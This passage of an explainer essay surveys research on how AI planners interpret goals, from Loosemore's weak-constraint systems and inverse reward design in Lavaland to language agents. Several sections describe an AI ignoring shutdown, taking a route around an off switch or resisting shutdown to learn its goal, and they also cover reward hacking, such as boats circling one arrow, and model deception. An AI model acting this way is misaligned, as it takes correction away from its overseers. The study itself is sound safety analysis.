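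These designs correspond roughly to the Canonical Logical AI and the swarm relaxation system. Loosemore set two conditions on the basic units of knowledge, or "atoms", in the logical machine. The atoms can't contain active machinery that would make their combinations behave unpredictably. They must also correspond clearly to things, so the machine can't spread "strawberry" over a cluster of atoms that mean nothing individually. These conditions apply only to the machine's core, so the machine could still use a neural network for vision.

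Swarm relaxation drops both conditions, so an atom may have no meaning of its own and may contain machinery that reacts to other atoms. The machine might still calculate utilities or degrees of truth, but Loosemore wrote that those numbers "would not play a pivotal role". The machine uses the same mechanism for its goals and its thinking.

The two machines would represent "strawberry" differently in the goal. In the logical machine, the goal might be a statement that the strawberries are in the kitchen, with a separate rule to determine whether a lump of charcoal still counts as a strawberry. The machine might store a thousand facts about fresh fruit that the rule doesn't use. In the swarm machine, the concept is a pattern that links redness, sweetness, juice, summer and dessert. Charcoal hardly fits that pattern, so the goal already contains some of the machine's background knowledge.

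### How weak constraints settle

The simplest networks of this kind consist of elements that are either on or off. Each link between two elements is a weak constraint. It has a positive weight if the two go together and a negative weight if they clash. The network keeps switching elements on and off to increase its overall fit,

fit = Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is 1 if element i is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between elements i and j, and the sum runs over all linked pairs. The network has settled when no single switch would improve the fit. Researchers often use the negative of this sum and call it energy, so a settled network is at an energy minimum.

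Loosemore's favourite precedent was the interactive activation model, a program that James McClelland and David Rumelhart developed around 1980 to explain how people recognise printed words. Suppose a blot covers part of the last letter of WORK, so that it could be a K or an R. The visible strokes support both letters equally. But the first three letters also support the word WORK, which in turn supports K, and there is no word WORR to support R. The model therefore settles on K without any explicit rule about blots. Loosemore recalled that the model had been a "bombshell" because it worked better than any step-by-step program, even though it contained only weak constraints.

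Loosemore thought that ordinary programs moved in this direction as they improved. For example, a program that has to answer quickly must sometimes cut a search short, so a careful programmer adds sanity checks to catch obviously stupid conclusions. Each check links one piece of reasoning to the rest of what the program knows, and so acts as a weak constraint on that reasoning. He proposed keeping the constraints and discarding the logic entirely. He acknowledged that, as a result, nobody could prove mathematically that such a system would behave correctly.

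In a network like this, the plan to use the flamethrower might gain 5 units of fit from clearing the beds so quickly, and lose a tenth of a unit to each of a thousand small facts about fruit, fire, kitchens and cooks. The total is 5 − 100 = −95, so the network settles with the plan switched off. This is much like the planner with a penalty, except that the penalty is spread across a thousand facts. The network would still choose the plan if the gain from speed were more than 100, but Loosemore's design avoids any single constraint that strong.

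As further support, he reported that every AI builder he had spoken to at the 2014 symposium said they would never put a utility function and a stack of goals into a real system. But the workshop was a small sample of people who shared his interests, and nobody there had built a machine of human-level ability with either design.

Vaniver raised the more general difficulty that if a machine can change its mind about what to value, the process by which it does so stays fixed. Loosemore saw no need to treat any goal as fixed. He said his opponents already accepted that a machine would revise a subgoal that clashed with the context, but wouldn't accept that it would do the same with its top goal. But a machine revises a subgoal because the subgoal serves a higher goal badly. A swarm machine has nothing above its constraints, so its good behavior depends on whether it has learned good ones.

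### Would thousands of constraints have to fail?

Loosemore believed that a few bad constraints would do little harm, because thousands of them would have to fail at once, and independently, for the machine to adopt an absurd plan. The reader who had worried about the machine's concepts doubted that errors in different constraints would be independent. Loosemore replied that there is "extreme independence between the constraints", and that because each one is small, a badly inconsistent belief can hardly survive.

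If he is right about independence, the argument is overwhelming. With 1,000 constraints, each with a 0.1 probability of being wrong about the flamethrower, an average of 100 will be wrong, and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. A majority would require more than 500 to be wrong, about 42 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of that is less than 1 in 10²²¹.

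Now suppose there is also a 0.05 probability of some shared cause that makes all 1,000 wrong together. The probability of a wrong majority is then at least 5 per cent, and a million constraints would be no safer than a thousand. Even a weaker connection does a lot of damage. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n constraints is only as steady as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

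independent ones. For 1,000 constraints and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten.

A single misunderstanding could make the constraints fail together. The machine's knowledge about freshness, desserts and the cook's temper all counts against the flamethrower because the machine understands that somebody wants to eat the strawberries. If it wrongly believed that the plants were diseased and the cook wanted them gone, hundreds of facts about plant hygiene would favour burning them. The constraints could also share a fault because the machine learned them all from the same material.

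Settling makes the elements depend on one another. People who look at a line drawing of a wire cube see one face in front, and after a while the cube seems to flip so that a different face is in front. Every corner flips at once. The corners agree with one another both before and after the flip, so the viewer can't use their agreement to tell which reading is correct. The mechanism that lets a network read WORK through a blot can also make all the other elements fit a mistaken reading.

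Loosemore relied on independence again when he answered the worry about strange concepts. He imagined explorers who translate a foreign verb as "cook", then discover it also covers carving initials on a tree and hitting somebody on the head with a rock. He argued that this kind of surprise could not happen between two minds made of weak constraints, because their concepts would converge. He thought the effect of any small group of constraints would shrink towards nothing, like the effect of a few molecules in a gas. When a reader asked for the mathematics, he said he was still working on the proof. The comparison assumes what he needed to show, because a few molecules make no difference to a gas only if the molecules move more or less independently.

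Loosemore's claim is still plausible for many ordinary mistakes. A typical error in a large network affects only a few connections, and the others can correct it, which is why people can read bad handwriting. But his claim is about the worst thing such a machine would ever do, and in that case a rare error shared by many connections matters more than all the independent ones.

### When people disagree

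Loosemore challenged his critics to describe any failure that could still happen in a machine with a massive number of constraints, and one critic suggested four. The machine might do nothing, because no plan satisfies every constraint. It might sterilise all humans to please those who want humanity to die out voluntarily. It might sterilise everyone with below-average intelligence or a genetic abnormality. Or it might put people with minority moral views into machines that rewrite their minds, so that nobody disagrees any more.

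Loosemore called the first suggestion an elementary error, because weak constraints are designed so that a system never has to satisfy all of them. He asked of the other suggestions why all the constraints against forced sterilisation should suddenly disappear. The critic replied that they hadn't disappeared but had been outweighed by other constraints, as they are in the minds of some real people. The critic guessed that almost any position would have the unreserved agreement of fewer than 70 per cent of people. The critic had deliberately chosen conclusions that were unpopular rather than incorrect, and thought Loosemore was rejecting them because he disliked them.

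History gives the critic some support. In the twentieth century, governments in several countries forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit, and many educated people approved. If human minds are swarm relaxation systems, as Loosemore believed, then such a system can conclude that forced sterilisation is acceptable.

Loosemore answered with an example from perception. When somebody looks at a scene, a thousand clues constrain the interpretation, and after the network settles, most or all of them agree, not just 70 per cent. If even one element strongly violates a constraint, the viewer's attention goes straight to it. The critic replied that friendliness has no such energy minimum, because whatever a machine does, a sizeable number of people will find it unfriendly. People have to decide what they are training the network to do before they can train it.

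The comparison with perception is weaker than Loosemore thought. The clues in a scene tend to agree because the same objects produced them, but people's wishes come from different lives and interests, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The critic suggested a market economy as a better comparison, since it also combines the separate constraints of seven billion participants, and asked whether it consistently avoids stupid conclusions.

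But this argument doesn't support the flamethrower example. People disagree about many things, but not about whether a cook who asks for strawberries wants charcoal, or whether they would like a machine to force them onto a dopamine drip. The third participant pointed out that "friendly" can mean either that a machine does no harm or that it creates a paradise, and that people already live with institutions that are unfriendly to them in some respects. A machine that only had to avoid plans that nearly everybody rejects would not need to settle every moral dispute first. Conflicting values would cause more trouble for a machine with a contested task, such as deciding how a country should treat genetic disease.

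Loosemore eventually decided that the subject needed a detailed technical book and proposed pausing the discussion until he had written one. Vaniver encouraged him and suggested that he examine at length whether a machine could solve only part of the problem of goals, learning what people wanted without pursuing it.

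## Lava in a grid world: a planner that treats its stated goal as evidence

Vaniver had said that a machine could compare its goal with its knowledge of people only if somebody worked out how to program the comparison. Two years later, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed something close to it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that treats the reward it receives as evidence of what its designer wanted, rather than as the definition of its task. The planner interprets that evidence using a model of how designers write rewards.

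In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants her robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then comes to lava, which Alice never considered. The value her reward gives lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive into it.

Rob knows much less than the machines in the earlier examples. The literal strawberry planner could predict that the cook would be furious, but Rob doesn't know that lava is dangerous or that Alice would object to it. It does know what kinds of ground Alice had in mind when she wrote the reward, so it can infer that she might have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava.

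### Reading a reward as evidence

Rob scores a route by its features, such as the number of steps on grass, dirt and lava. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a reward is simply a list of weights. Alice's stated weights are the goal statement. The true weights, which Rob never sees, represent the intended goal. Rob works out how probable each candidate for the true weights is:

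P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate, and P(w) is the prior, the probability Rob gave w before seeing Alice's reward. To find φ, Rob imagines following the stated reward in the environment Alice designed it for, and averages the features of the resulting routes. The product w·φ is the score those routes would earn if w were the true goal. If that score is high, Alice would have had good reason to write the reward she did, so w becomes more probable.

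The number β represents how good a designer Rob assumes Alice is. If β is zero, Rob learns nothing from her reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. It keeps Rob from favouring a candidate merely because almost any reward would have scored well under it.

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that favours dirt and one that favours grass. In her lava-free environment, the reward that matches her true preference leads to routes worth 3 points to her, and the other leads to routes worth nothing. With β = 1, an Alice who prefers dirt will write the dirt reward with probability e³ / (e³ + 1), or about 95 per cent. An Alice who prefers grass will write it by mistake about 5 per cent of the time. If Rob starts with four equally likely candidates and then receives the dirt reward, its beliefs change as follows:

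| Candidate for the true goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt is better, lava is harmless | 25% | 47.6% |
| Dirt is better, lava costs 20 points | 25% | 47.6% |
| Grass is better, lava is harmless | 25% | 2.4% |
| Grass is better, lava costs 20 points | 25% | 2.4% |

Rob has learned a lot about grass but nothing about lava, because none of the routes in Alice's environment crosses lava. Lava's weight therefore never affects w·φ, and the probability that lava is harmful stays the same as in the prior.

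Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues compared this to the way people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Rob likewise draws inferences from Alice's choice of this reward over the others available to her.

Finding Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because Rob has to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. The researchers tried two shortcuts. In one, Rob considers only a random sample of those rewards. In the other, it works out how it would behave in Alice's environment under her stated reward, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it. This lets it apply inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method for inferring people's goals from what they do.

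### Going round the lava

These probabilities alone do not keep Rob out of the lava. Suppose that crossing it saves 4 points of travel, and that lava is either harmless or loses Rob 20 points. If both are equally likely, the expected loss is 10 points, so a planner that maximises expected reward goes round. If the chance of harm is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is 1 point and the same planner crosses. The threshold between crossing and going round is 20 per cent. Alice's reward gives Rob no information about this probability, so the planner's safety depends on the prior that its programmers chose.

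An expected-value planner also makes little use of its uncertainty. As the researchers pointed out, it behaves exactly like a planner with a single reward whose weights are the averages of all the candidates' weights. They therefore gave Rob a more cautious rule. Rob draws a sample of candidates from its updated beliefs, finds the worst score each route could receive from any of them, and takes the route whose worst score is highest:

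chosen route = the route r with the largest value of min over sampled w of w·φ(r)

If going round counts as zero, crossing scores 4 at best and −16 at worst, so Rob goes round. It does so even if the chance of harm is 5 per cent, as long as at least one candidate in the sample treats lava as harmful. A random sample of 50 candidates will include no such candidate about 8 per cent of the time, and a sample of 20 about 36 per cent of the time, so the prior still matters, though less than before.

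In tests, the rule worked better when Rob took the worst case separately at each step rather than once for the entire route. A sampled candidate is then useful even if it gives a low score to only one kind of ground. Rob did best when the zero point was the average of what it would have encountered in Alice's original environment, which gave it a reason to prefer familiar routes.

This caution also makes Rob miss opportunities. Suppose Rob would lose 4 points travelling to an unfamiliar object that is equally likely to be worth 20 points or nothing. Fetching it would gain 6 points on average, but Rob leaves it because the worst case is a loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

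### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the planner in Lavaland, a simulated grid world. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers compared the planner with a robot that took the stated reward literally, and counted how often each entered a lava cell.

In the two simpler versions, the robots could detect the kinds of ground directly. One version introduced lava after the designer had written the reward. The other gave the robots two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A literal robot whose reward relied on the first sensor could head for the lava. Rob took into account that the training map gave it no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it headed for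 the target that both sensors recognised.

The harder versions had no lava detector. Instead, the robots received 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the kind of ground. The designer wanted the target to be worth 1 point, dirt 0.1 and grass -0.2, and fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of these three. Rob still avoided lava much better than the literal robot, though nobody had told it that lava existed. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because every lava cell had to get one of those labels, and sometimes it was "target".

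These worlds are small, and the designer was simulated in a few lines of code. But the planner does reject a literal plan before carrying it out, because of how it interprets its goal.

Later work tried to get more information from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them as separate pieces of evidence. A single environment with lava in it could then answer Rob's question. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asks its designer to choose between possible rewards, and the robot picks the comparisons that would teach it the most. This robot did substantially better than the original design in test environments.

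### Why Rob would ask, and when it would stop

Rob could also propose crossing the lava and let Alice stop it. If she always knows whether the lava is harmful, then at even odds of harm the proposal is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, which is better than going round. At a 5 per cent chance of harm it is worth 3.8 points, compared with 3 for crossing without asking. Rob gains in both cases because Alice has information it lacks.

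In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that a robot unsure of its goal has an incentive to leave its off switch working. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this depends on the robot's uncertainty being well calibrated and the person being a good enough judge. If Alice gives the wrong answer one time in five and the chance of harm is 5 per cent, asking her is worth only 2.88 points, so Rob does better to cross without asking. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues had already noted a third condition. If the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

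As Rob becomes more certain, Alice's answer becomes less useful to it, and once Rob is completely certain, her answer has no use. That is harmless if Rob is right. But if its prior gave harmful lava zero probability, no evidence could change that, because Rob updates its beliefs by multiplication and zero times anything is zero. It would have to explain Alice's screams by some other candidate, perhaps that she dislikes the engine's noise. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues warned that their method could not be expected to work unless the candidates included something close to the true goal.

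The rule for reading the evidence can also be wrong. If Rob mistakenly believed that Alice had tested her reward on maps with lava in the way, it would take her silence as a sign that she didn't mind lava. The model also treats a designer's mistakes as random, but real designers may all tend to forget the same things. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a related limit for robots that infer goals from people's actions. If the best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal, seeing a person take it cannot make the robot certain of the true goal, however rational it assumes the person to be.

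Programmers who use inverse reward design still have to write a correct rule for inferring the goal, even though they don't have to write the goal itself correctly. Bensinger had raised the same difficulty about instructions like "follow what I mean".

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed how a mistake in that rule could make a robot ignore its operators. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is.

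In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, and only the person knows which. In 90 per cent of cases, the robot has the right formula. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

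Both of those numbers are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. No value of θ would change its choice, even though it still has the right kind of uncertainty and may learn the correct value from the person's advice. The fault and the dangerous value occur together in 5 per cent of games, and the robot loses 50 points in each. This lowers the average score by 2.5 points, in a game where nobody can win more than 2.

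Carey then added a shutdown instruction, and the faulty robot ignored that too. The earlier off-switch results do not cover this case because they assume the robot's beliefs about its reward are correct. If the programmers hard-coded obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person could earn 0.9 points on average. But when Carey gave the faulty robot a route around the place where the instruction worked, it took that route.

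Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that keeps working when the rest of the program is wrong. The robot should also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thought the CIRL framework could probably describe such a system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds in obedience, through a small set of utilities that guarantee it in a one-step version of the off-switch problem.

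### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky argued that a robot might stop deferring to people even if its program had no bugs. He called this the problem of fully updated deference. In *updated deference*, an AI considers three possible goals and believes that people know which one is right.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose the three goals are equally likely, and the AI would score 100 for pursuing the right one and 0 for either of the others. If it guesses, its expected score is about 33. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently than the AI would, and score 60, so it prefers shutdown to guessing. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then score nearly 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

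Making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal from people probably wouldn't prevent this, because it would then have little reason to expect people to pursue that goal after switching it off. If their behaviour reflects the right goal, the AI can learn from it. The AI will average over any uncertainty that no observation can remove and act as if it had a single fixed goal, as Rob would if it maximised expected reward.

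This matters most when the planner's list of possible goals leaves out the right one. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that relays a debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, describes a hypothetical AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It sincerely wants to know which colour that is, but when people tell it "red", it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

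Russell, a co-author of *Inverse Reward Design*, replied that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal that didn't involve paperclips. He would give the AI a weak prior that ruled out very little. The AI would act cautiously and ask permission as long as it had more to learn. Even if the prior excluded the true goal, it might include one so similar that pursuing it would give people 99.9 per cent of what they wanted. Russell thought this would probably still be far better than they could manage alone.

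He also rejected the complaint that programmers had swapped one impossible task for another. He wrote that people can write down a method for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number and prove that the method works, even though nobody can guess the answer.

Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would be much simpler than a list of them, but he argued that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected any rule people currently know how to state to end up far from human values. The essay's author thought the two men's real disagreement was about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that nobody could correct.

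Russell is right that the paperclip example presupposes the failure it is supposed to demonstrate. But he also makes a large assumption with his figure of 99.9 per cent, because it measures the error by how little people would lose. Like the recogniser of smiles, a set of candidate goals might look nearly perfect in everyday situations and still omit whatever makes a superintelligence's preferred plan wrong. Yudkowsky's claim about every rule that people know how to state is a forecast, which he did not prove.

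### Language models that guess what the user wants

The 2022 essay also questioned whether this approach is practical, since engineers build most modern AI systems by adjusting a network until it scores well, and that process has no obvious place for a list of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) similarly argues that training chatbots to produce single answers that people rate highly discourages them from asking questions or hedging. Russell replied to the essay that future systems might combine learned networks with more conventional programming.

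Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built a system along these lines, called REVOIR (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). When a user makes an ambiguous request, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its response. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty for asking. In Rob's position, with a 5 per cent chance of harm, it would ask Alice if the penalty were less than 0.8 points, and otherwise it would cross.

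One of their tests used a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Language models played the users, and the researchers have not yet tested the system with real people.

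In a second test, on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when researchers let them reason for longer. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers, without considering whether they had understood the question. Longer reasoning alone therefore did not make them more attentive to what the user might have meant.

REVOIR eases one of Rob's problems, because its programmers don't have to list the candidate goals in advance. A language model can predict that people avoid lava. But in the question-answering test REVOIR used only five candidates at a time, and those could easily omit an unlikely disaster. The same language model also proposed the meanings, simulated the user and evaluated the answers, so one error could affect all three steps.

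A user's prompt is much like Alice's reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt as an imperfect stand-in for the user's intent, so a plan can follow the prompt literally and still miss the intent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a simpler form of caution for systems that choose answers using an imperfect score. It keeps the same score but adjusts how hard the system optimises it, without trying to infer a better goal.

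In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of some well-known grid worlds, including one with lava. In one run, GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava but misjudged its own position and moved into the lava. The model was trying to reach the gap, so this was a navigation failure.

Another of their worlds, a boat race, comes closer to a literal plan. The boat earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, and its designers want it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on the points alone, and the models learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 points, but their score on a hidden measure of real progress ended near zero, out of a possible 50 or so. The prompts did not explain the purpose of the race, so this does not show that the models knew they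 were defeating it. But the points defined success during training, and nothing rewarded the models for working out what the designers wanted.

Rob is a fair example of the kind of planner Loosemore had in mind, one that treats its goal statement as uncertain and changes its plan accordingly. Rob does this without the vast knowledge of people that Loosemore thought would make the difference. But Lavaland also supports his critics, who had said that a planner would do this only if somebody designed it to. The literal robot had the same sensors and stated reward as Rob, but it drove into the lava far more often.

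## Language-model agents: goals given in ordinary English

The robot in Lavaland had information about which kinds of ground its designer had in mind, but none about what people think of lava. Before anyone gives a language model a task, its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge quantity of human writing. That training enables it to explain why people avoid lava, what a cook wants strawberries for, and why people wouldn't want a machine to put them on a dopamine drip.

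Engineers turn a language model into an agent by letting its output control tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The goal statement is written in ordinary English, and one network both interprets it and chooses what to do. This is much closer to a shared design than any working planner Loosemore and his critics could have cited.

### One network for every step

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe language agents, which keep files of sentences that serve as their beliefs, desires, plans and observations. An ordinary program selects sentences from the files, passes them to the language model and acts on the reply.

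Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a "memory stream", a log of everything it observes. The log soon becomes too long to use whole, so the language model rates the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It also adds general conclusions about the resident's values and relationships to the log. Each day it uses this material to write a plan, which it can revise in response to events. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was talking about his chances.

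An office agent works in much the same way. Suppose Ana tells one to clear her inbox before she goes on holiday. She wants it to answer the easy messages, file the newsletters and leave her a short list of messages that need her attention. Deleting everything would satisfy the literal request. The program gives the model her request, a list of available commands and some recent messages. The model drafts a few steps, perhaps notes that one message contains an unpaid invoice, and writes a command to open it. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next command.

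This loop has no separate utility function, the U in the textbook formula for expected utility. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program usually picks a likely one, so these probabilities take the place of plan scores. Ana's request and the facts about her invoice go through the same network, and both can affect every step. Deleting everything is improbable because the model has learned how a competent assistant behaves.

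A low probability doesn't rule out a plan, though, and the model may never compare the plan with what Ana meant unless something in its input prompts it to. It can also guess at something her request leaves out when it should ask.

### Common sense in place of a formula

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid the usual ways a written score goes wrong. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to turn the red brick over. A language agent would instead receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and its language model wouldn't classify turning a brick over as following that instruction.

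They apply the same reasoning to cases where a machine is scored correctly but learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves. A language agent told to open chests would understand that spare keys are useless. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and nobody could tell from its training whether it was looking for the colour or the shape. Designers could tell a language agent which one mattered.

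This version of the "dumb superintelligence" objection is much stronger than Loosemore's, because he had to imagine a machine whose knowledge of the world would shape its goals, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could point to working programs. They also thought people would find these agents easier to supervise, because their goals and plans are written in sentences anyone can read. The agent could be given a checking step, in which a less capable model would grade each plan for danger and stop the agent if it judged a plan too dangerous.

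To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carlsmith had broken this risk into a chain of claims and given each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. In one version of their calculation, they reduced three of the four probabilities by large factors, and in another by smaller ones.

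| Claim, assuming AGI exists | Carlsmith's estimate | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build than AGI that doesn't | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
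| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't add evidence. The first version divides Carlsmith's figure by 200 (10 × 2 × 10), using factors of ten and two that were chosen to stand for "very substantially" and "moderately". The reductions also share some assumptions. If the sentences in an agent's files don't reliably show what the agent will do, the agent is harder to build safely and harder to catch. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the assumptions fail and the risk stays at 10 per cent, the overall risk is about 2 per cent, roughly forty times the 0.05 per cent that dividing by 200 gives.

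Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the underlying model was unlikely to develop goals of its own and insert them into its plans, because nobody tells the model that its answers are driving an agent and running the agent doesn't change the model's weights. They also discussed an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 gave reasoning for answers suggested by a biased prompt without mentioning the bias. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4, it didn't make the same mistake. A reader of the version they posted to a forum was less reassured, recalling that Paul Christiano, working on a similar scheme, had worried about attacks on the base model and proposed burdensome protections. The reader saw no comparable discussion in their work.

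Their answer about the underlying model is now badly out of date. Developers now train models to work as agents, using inputs that describe the tools and the job. Such a model has plenty of information about the effects its answers will have, and training has adjusted its weights according to how well it did similar jobs.

### How training can separate words from actions

That training usually includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The user still gives the agent a goal in English, but training has made the agent more likely to respond to such requests in ways that scored well.

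Suppose developers train Ana's agent on thousands of inboxes and mark each attempt by the share of messages it removes. Deleting everything earns 1. Doing what the user wants earns 0.7, because three messages in ten still need an answer. If the training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and finds the best trade-off between penalty and score, then

new odds of the literal plan = old odds × exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

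Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the literal and intended plans, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model deletes everything in 2 per cent of its attempts, the trained model does so in 29 per cent when β is 0.1 and in 89 per cent when β is 0.05.

During this training, nobody asks the model what "clear my inbox" means, so if Ana asks it afterwards, it may well give the same sensible answer as before. The same network handles her question and her request, but training has changed its response to the request far more than its response to the question. Using one network for both therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will act on the meaning it can state.

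By the same formula, if the scorer instead rates the intended plan higher by the same margin, then with β at 0.05 the literal plan falls from one attempt in fifty to about one in 20,000. Training on many tasks where the sensible reading scores best could make the model more likely to follow that reading on other tasks. Much depends on how often the scorer's ratings differ from the user's preferences, and on whether what the model learns in those cases carries over to other tasks.

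Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples show that human feedback doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent being trained with such feedback to grasp a ball held its arm between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp it. InstructGPT, an early model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. It seems to have learned to be helpful whether or not the request was harmful.

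### Small errands before large ones

Even if training produced an over-literal agent, somebody would still have to put it in a position to do great damage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that this is unlikely. They discuss the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, and object that organisations don't hand consequential decisions to untested systems. A system has to perform reliably in less critical work first, and one that takes commands too literally would fail there.

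Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a robot that somebody sends to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down at once and its makers would redesign it. Loosemore's ally had made a similar point with the quiz program Watson. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on customers to reject an over-literal machine. They don't claim that such a machine would be unable to learn, so their argument is compatible with a machine that is very capable and has a bad goal.

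The argument works well for ordinary literalness. Suppose a robot takes a damagingly literal reading of one errand in 10,000. There is about a 90 per cent chance that a trial of 1,000 errands would not reveal the fault. But once robots of that model run a million errands a day, they will cause about a hundred such incidents daily, nearly all of them minor, and the makers would hear about them long before anyone put the robot in charge of a steel mill.

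Past behaviour is a less reliable guide to what an agent will do if its behaviour depends on what it can do. A robot that fetches a banana looks harmless until it acquires a plasma cannon. A robot with only a shopping bag might pay for its paperclips every time because it has no faster way to get them, so a thousand honest trips would be little evidence of what it would do if it controlled the shop's suppliers.

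Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that behaves well in tests and badly once it has power. They acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem. In their view, developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception, and institutions have further protections, such as financial controls. They also accept that reinforcement learning on a single objective over a long period is notorious for producing unwanted behaviour, but they expect agents trained this way to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open-ended conditions of the real world.

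That last claim is a forecast about how agents will be trained. An agent trained entirely on one badly chosen score might indeed be useless outside its game, but one that learned first from human writing and then from a flawed scorer can be useful in most of its work and still have bad habits where the scorer was wrong. Customers may tolerate those habits if the agent saves them enough time.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to the essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can rely on controlling it without also giving it acceptable goals. The dispute about speed matters most here, because a sequence of trials protects people only if somebody is prepared to stop at each stage, and a company whose rivals have already moved on has a reason to cut the trials short.

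### Barnett and the missing value function

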